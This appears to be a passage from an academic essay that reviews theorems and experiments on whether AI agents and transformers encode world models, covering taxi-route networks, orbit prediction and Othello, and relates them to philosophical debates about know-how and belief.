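She should therefore isolate the patient if *p* is greater than 1/(5*q*). If she switches at *p* = 0.5, the observer can infer that *q* is 0.4. If she switches at 0.8 once everyone on her ward is vaccinated, *q* must have fallen to 0.25, so the vaccine prevents some infections. The observer can learn the rest of the network by asking similar questions about other variables.

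If the doctor is imperfect, the observer can infer the infection rate only approximately. Suppose her decisions may fall short of the best by up to δ points on average. The observer then knows only that 5*pq* was between 1 − δ and 1 + δ when she switched. With δ = 0.1 and a switch at 0.5, the infection rate could be anything from 0.36 to 0.44. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and that the model may omit weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose well after such changes.

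The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes far more robustness than even the better policies tested on LIBERO-Plus showed. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that withstands fewer changes would reveal a less complete model. They also exclude decisions that alter the surroundings, such as moving a cup with a robot arm, though they expect that the proof could work without this restriction.

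### Recovering a model from many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers actions that do alter the surroundings. This time the surroundings work the same way throughout and the goals vary. The agent can see everything about its current state, there are finitely many states, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal may be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.5, for example, it must succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent would.

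An observer can use an agent's choices to estimate the probability that a given action, in a given state, leads to a given next state. Imagine a robot pushing a stiff door that opens with unknown probability *P* on each push. The observer gives the robot the goal of either turning left and then opening the door on at most *k* of 100 pushes, or turning right and then opening it on more than *k*. If *P* is 0.7, a competent robot turns right when *k* is 50 and left when *k* is 90. It switches when *k* is near 70, so the observer can estimate *P* by varying *k* and watching which way the robot turns first, without waiting to see whether the door opens.

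Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate *P̂* satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For *P* = 0.5 and sequences of 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.07 if δ is 0.1 and at most 0.22 if δ is 0.9. With 10,001 sub-goals, it is at most about 0.02 even if δ is 0.9. So if an agent can pursue long enough sequences, its policy must encode an accurate model, even if the agent does far worse than a perfect one.

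For rare events, however, the error can exceed the probability itself. If *P* is 0.001, with 101 sub-goals and δ = 0.1, the error may be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times *P*. A policy can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without encoding anything useful about a fault that occurs once in a thousand attempts, whereas strong safety makes no exception for rare faults.

Agents that pursue only immediate results need no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may show by its choices only which action is most likely to work, and not how likely any particular result is. This matters for Pavese's account of means-end beliefs because an agent could always choose the best available method without encoding whether that method was likely enough to succeed.

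In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, every agent that Richens and colleagues trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, relax the assumption that the agent sees everything, but they require that the observer can keep resetting the situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims a similar result for partial observation and randomness.

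Pursuing new goals takes less causal knowledge than coping with new surroundings. If two features of a scene always change together, an agent can plan perfectly without information about which causes the other. It needs that information only if somebody might interfere with one of them.

### Encoding a fact and believing it

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) published a version of the same paper as *General agents need world models*. "Contain" describes the result better than "need", because the theorem is about what an observer can work out from the policy. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses the model, for example to plan, and that they can't make "deeper epistemological claims" about what it knows.

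This caution is right, because people's behavior also encodes facts that they don't believe. The ball players misdescribe their own eye movements, but a scientist with enough recordings of those movements could learn a lot about how balls fly, even if the players believed none of it.

Leonard Savage had already derived beliefs from choices, proving that someone whose preferences are consistent enough can be described as maximising some utility given some set of beliefs. But Richens and colleagues object that one might fit such beliefs even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. Their own theorem assumes that the agent really succeeds, so the recovered model has to match the world. They add that if one assumes only that the agent does well *by the standards of its own model*, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is true. This is closer to recovering beliefs,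 but it assumes that the agent has a model.

One has to look inside an agent, or change something and see what the agent does, to find out whether an encoded fact guides it the way a belief would.

### The taxi and the detour

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to give directions in Manhattan. Each training example listed a start, a destination and the moves between them, such as north or southwest. One network was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third on random walks. Nearly every move in their output was legal. For pairs of start and destination that were not in its training data, the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

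Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks had learned the street map. A network that had learned it should allow the same continuations after any two routes that reach the same corner with the same destination ahead. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the networks trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and 0.05, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, they got streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

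They also imposed detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal move that still left enough moves to reach the destination. The table gives the percentage of rides that were still valid. The detours were random except in the last row, where the researchers used the legal move that the network ranked lowest.

| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
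|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on shortest routes with altered distances | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Trained on random walks, worst detours | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

In the 1% column, each move has a 1% chance of a detour. The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 moves, so about a third of rides should include at least one detour. The first network failed on 31% of rides, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a ride fail. The third network, trained on routes that wandered all over the city, handled detours at half of its moves.

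Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the networks had come close to recovering the map. Later work contradicts them about the third network, whose map was accurate and guided its moves. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) read the taxi's location from the network's internal activity. For 99.6% of intersections, their reading was correct at least 90% of the time. They also edited the activity so that it represented the taxi as being at a different intersection. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then made the right move for the new position in more than half of the trials.

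Beckmann and colleagues think the network often fails because it loses track of where the taxi is. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far off, the pattern for the current intersection weakens and the pattern for another can take over. The network may then propose a move that is legal at that other intersection but not at the one where the taxi is. Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 pairs of routes and found the correct intersection represented after both routes in every pair, including 94 that failed the continuation test. The low score on that test therefore doesn't show that the network confuses the two routes.

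When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, success with the worst detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9% in their version of the test. This supports their explanation, but about three quarters of the failures remained. Some failures may come from the length of the rides. In one of their tests, rides typically started 32 moves from the destination, compared with about nine in training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) therefore limits its test to rides that don't require planning further ahead than those in training, so that a failure is more likely to reflect a faulty map.

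The original conclusion largely holds for the networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could read off only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections to the same standard, and these networks almost never got through the hardest detours. The first network is therefore a good example of skilful performance in ordinary conditions without much of a map.

### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict well with a model that is of little use for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. The researchers wanted to know whether the network resembled Johannes Kepler, who could predict orbits by fitting ellipses to them, or Isaac Newton, who explained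 orbits with a law of force that applies to much else.

They reasoned that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples to learn other quantities that depend on it. So they trained it further on a small sample of the forces acting on planets and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. Then they had it predict the strength of the force in many solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. For five samples, the program found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is a mass, so distance made no difference. When a predictor was given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

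Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network no sign that neighbouring bins were close together. The network had learned only a rough map of space, and this made it hard to work out distances, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors didn't build up. Their network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, when given a long record of past positions, but represented forces, as Newton did, when given only the last few.

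So the earlier result shows only that transformers can predict accurately without learning the law, not that they can't learn it. Kepler's model correctly describes where an undisturbed planet goes, and we need Newton's laws only for other questions, such as where a spacecraft will go after firing its engine. A means-end belief has to be right about what a method achieves, but it doesn't require a correct theory of why the method works. For example, a cook can know how to set an egg without knowing why heat sets it.

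Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained networks on records of games and then used them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. A board with this kind of error is enough for choosing a legal move, but not for counting who is ahead.

None of these experiments contradicts the theorems. The orbit network only made predictions, and the taxi networks that lacked a good map were also the ones that couldn't handle detours.

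### Two readings of the same networks

An intellectualist can welcome the theorems, since the facts that an observer recovers are about which actions lead to which results, and means-end beliefs are about the same facts. She can also explain why the random-walk network fails despite its good map. For intellectualists, as Pavese notes in *Skill in Epistemology II*, the question is how one could do the thing *oneself*, and a map doesn't answer that for someone who is wrong about where she is. When the network loses track of its position, it has something like a false belief about which way leads from there to the destination.

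The shortest-route network is a harder case for her, because it finds its way to new destinations 99% of the time with very little of a map. She could say either that it has something like a true belief about each route, without any general knowledge of the streets, or that it doesn't know how to get there. The second answer seems too harsh, because a visitor who has memorised the way from her hotel to the station still knows how to get there, even if she would be lost if one street were closed. On Hawley's account, the visitor has this know-how in the circumstances that she usually meets. The network's failures on detours show that its success is fragile and that it doesn't know how to reach its destination when the route keeps changing, but not that it never knew how.

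An anti-intellectualist can point out that both theorems start from an ability. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, so she can say that the model is just the ability under another description. She can add that a good map is not enough for success. Beckmann and colleagues tested a smaller network, also trained on random walks, whose map was of similar quality to the larger one's. The smaller network completed 77.5% of the hardest detours and the larger one 63.1%. The smaller network used its map better, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle held that exercising know-how need not be an exercise of knowledge-that.

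The edits to the taxi's position count against the idea that the model is only a redescription. Researchers changed an internal state that represented the taxi's location, and the network's moves changed to suit the new location. The state therefore has part of the role of a belief. But the experiments don't show that it has the rest of that role, such as combining with other information to answer a question that isn't about the next move. Whether a state with such a narrow role is a belief depends on what counts as a belief, which the two sides already disagreed about in the case of the ball players.

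Philosophers have begun to discuss what language models know, but little work applies the debate about know-how to them. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have tacit knowledge in the sense Martin Davies defined in 1990, which roughly requires a single internal state to be the common cause of a whole family of related responses. Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions, but Budding argues that features of newer designs satisfy them. The map in the random-walk network looks like a good candidate, since the state for one intersection influences the choice of moves on every ride that passes through it. Tacit knowledge of this kind would give intellectualists an attitude to a proposition without requiring the network to be able to state it. An anti-intellectualist could accept Budding's whole argument and still deny that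 such a state gives the network its ability to drive.

Even a correct model that guides every action doesn't fully settle the question about safety. Both theorems apply to the agent once it has its policy, so they don't rule out Nora's kind of luck. Even if a slightly different training run would have produced a network with a false map, the network with the true map is just as successful, and an observer would recover the same model from it.
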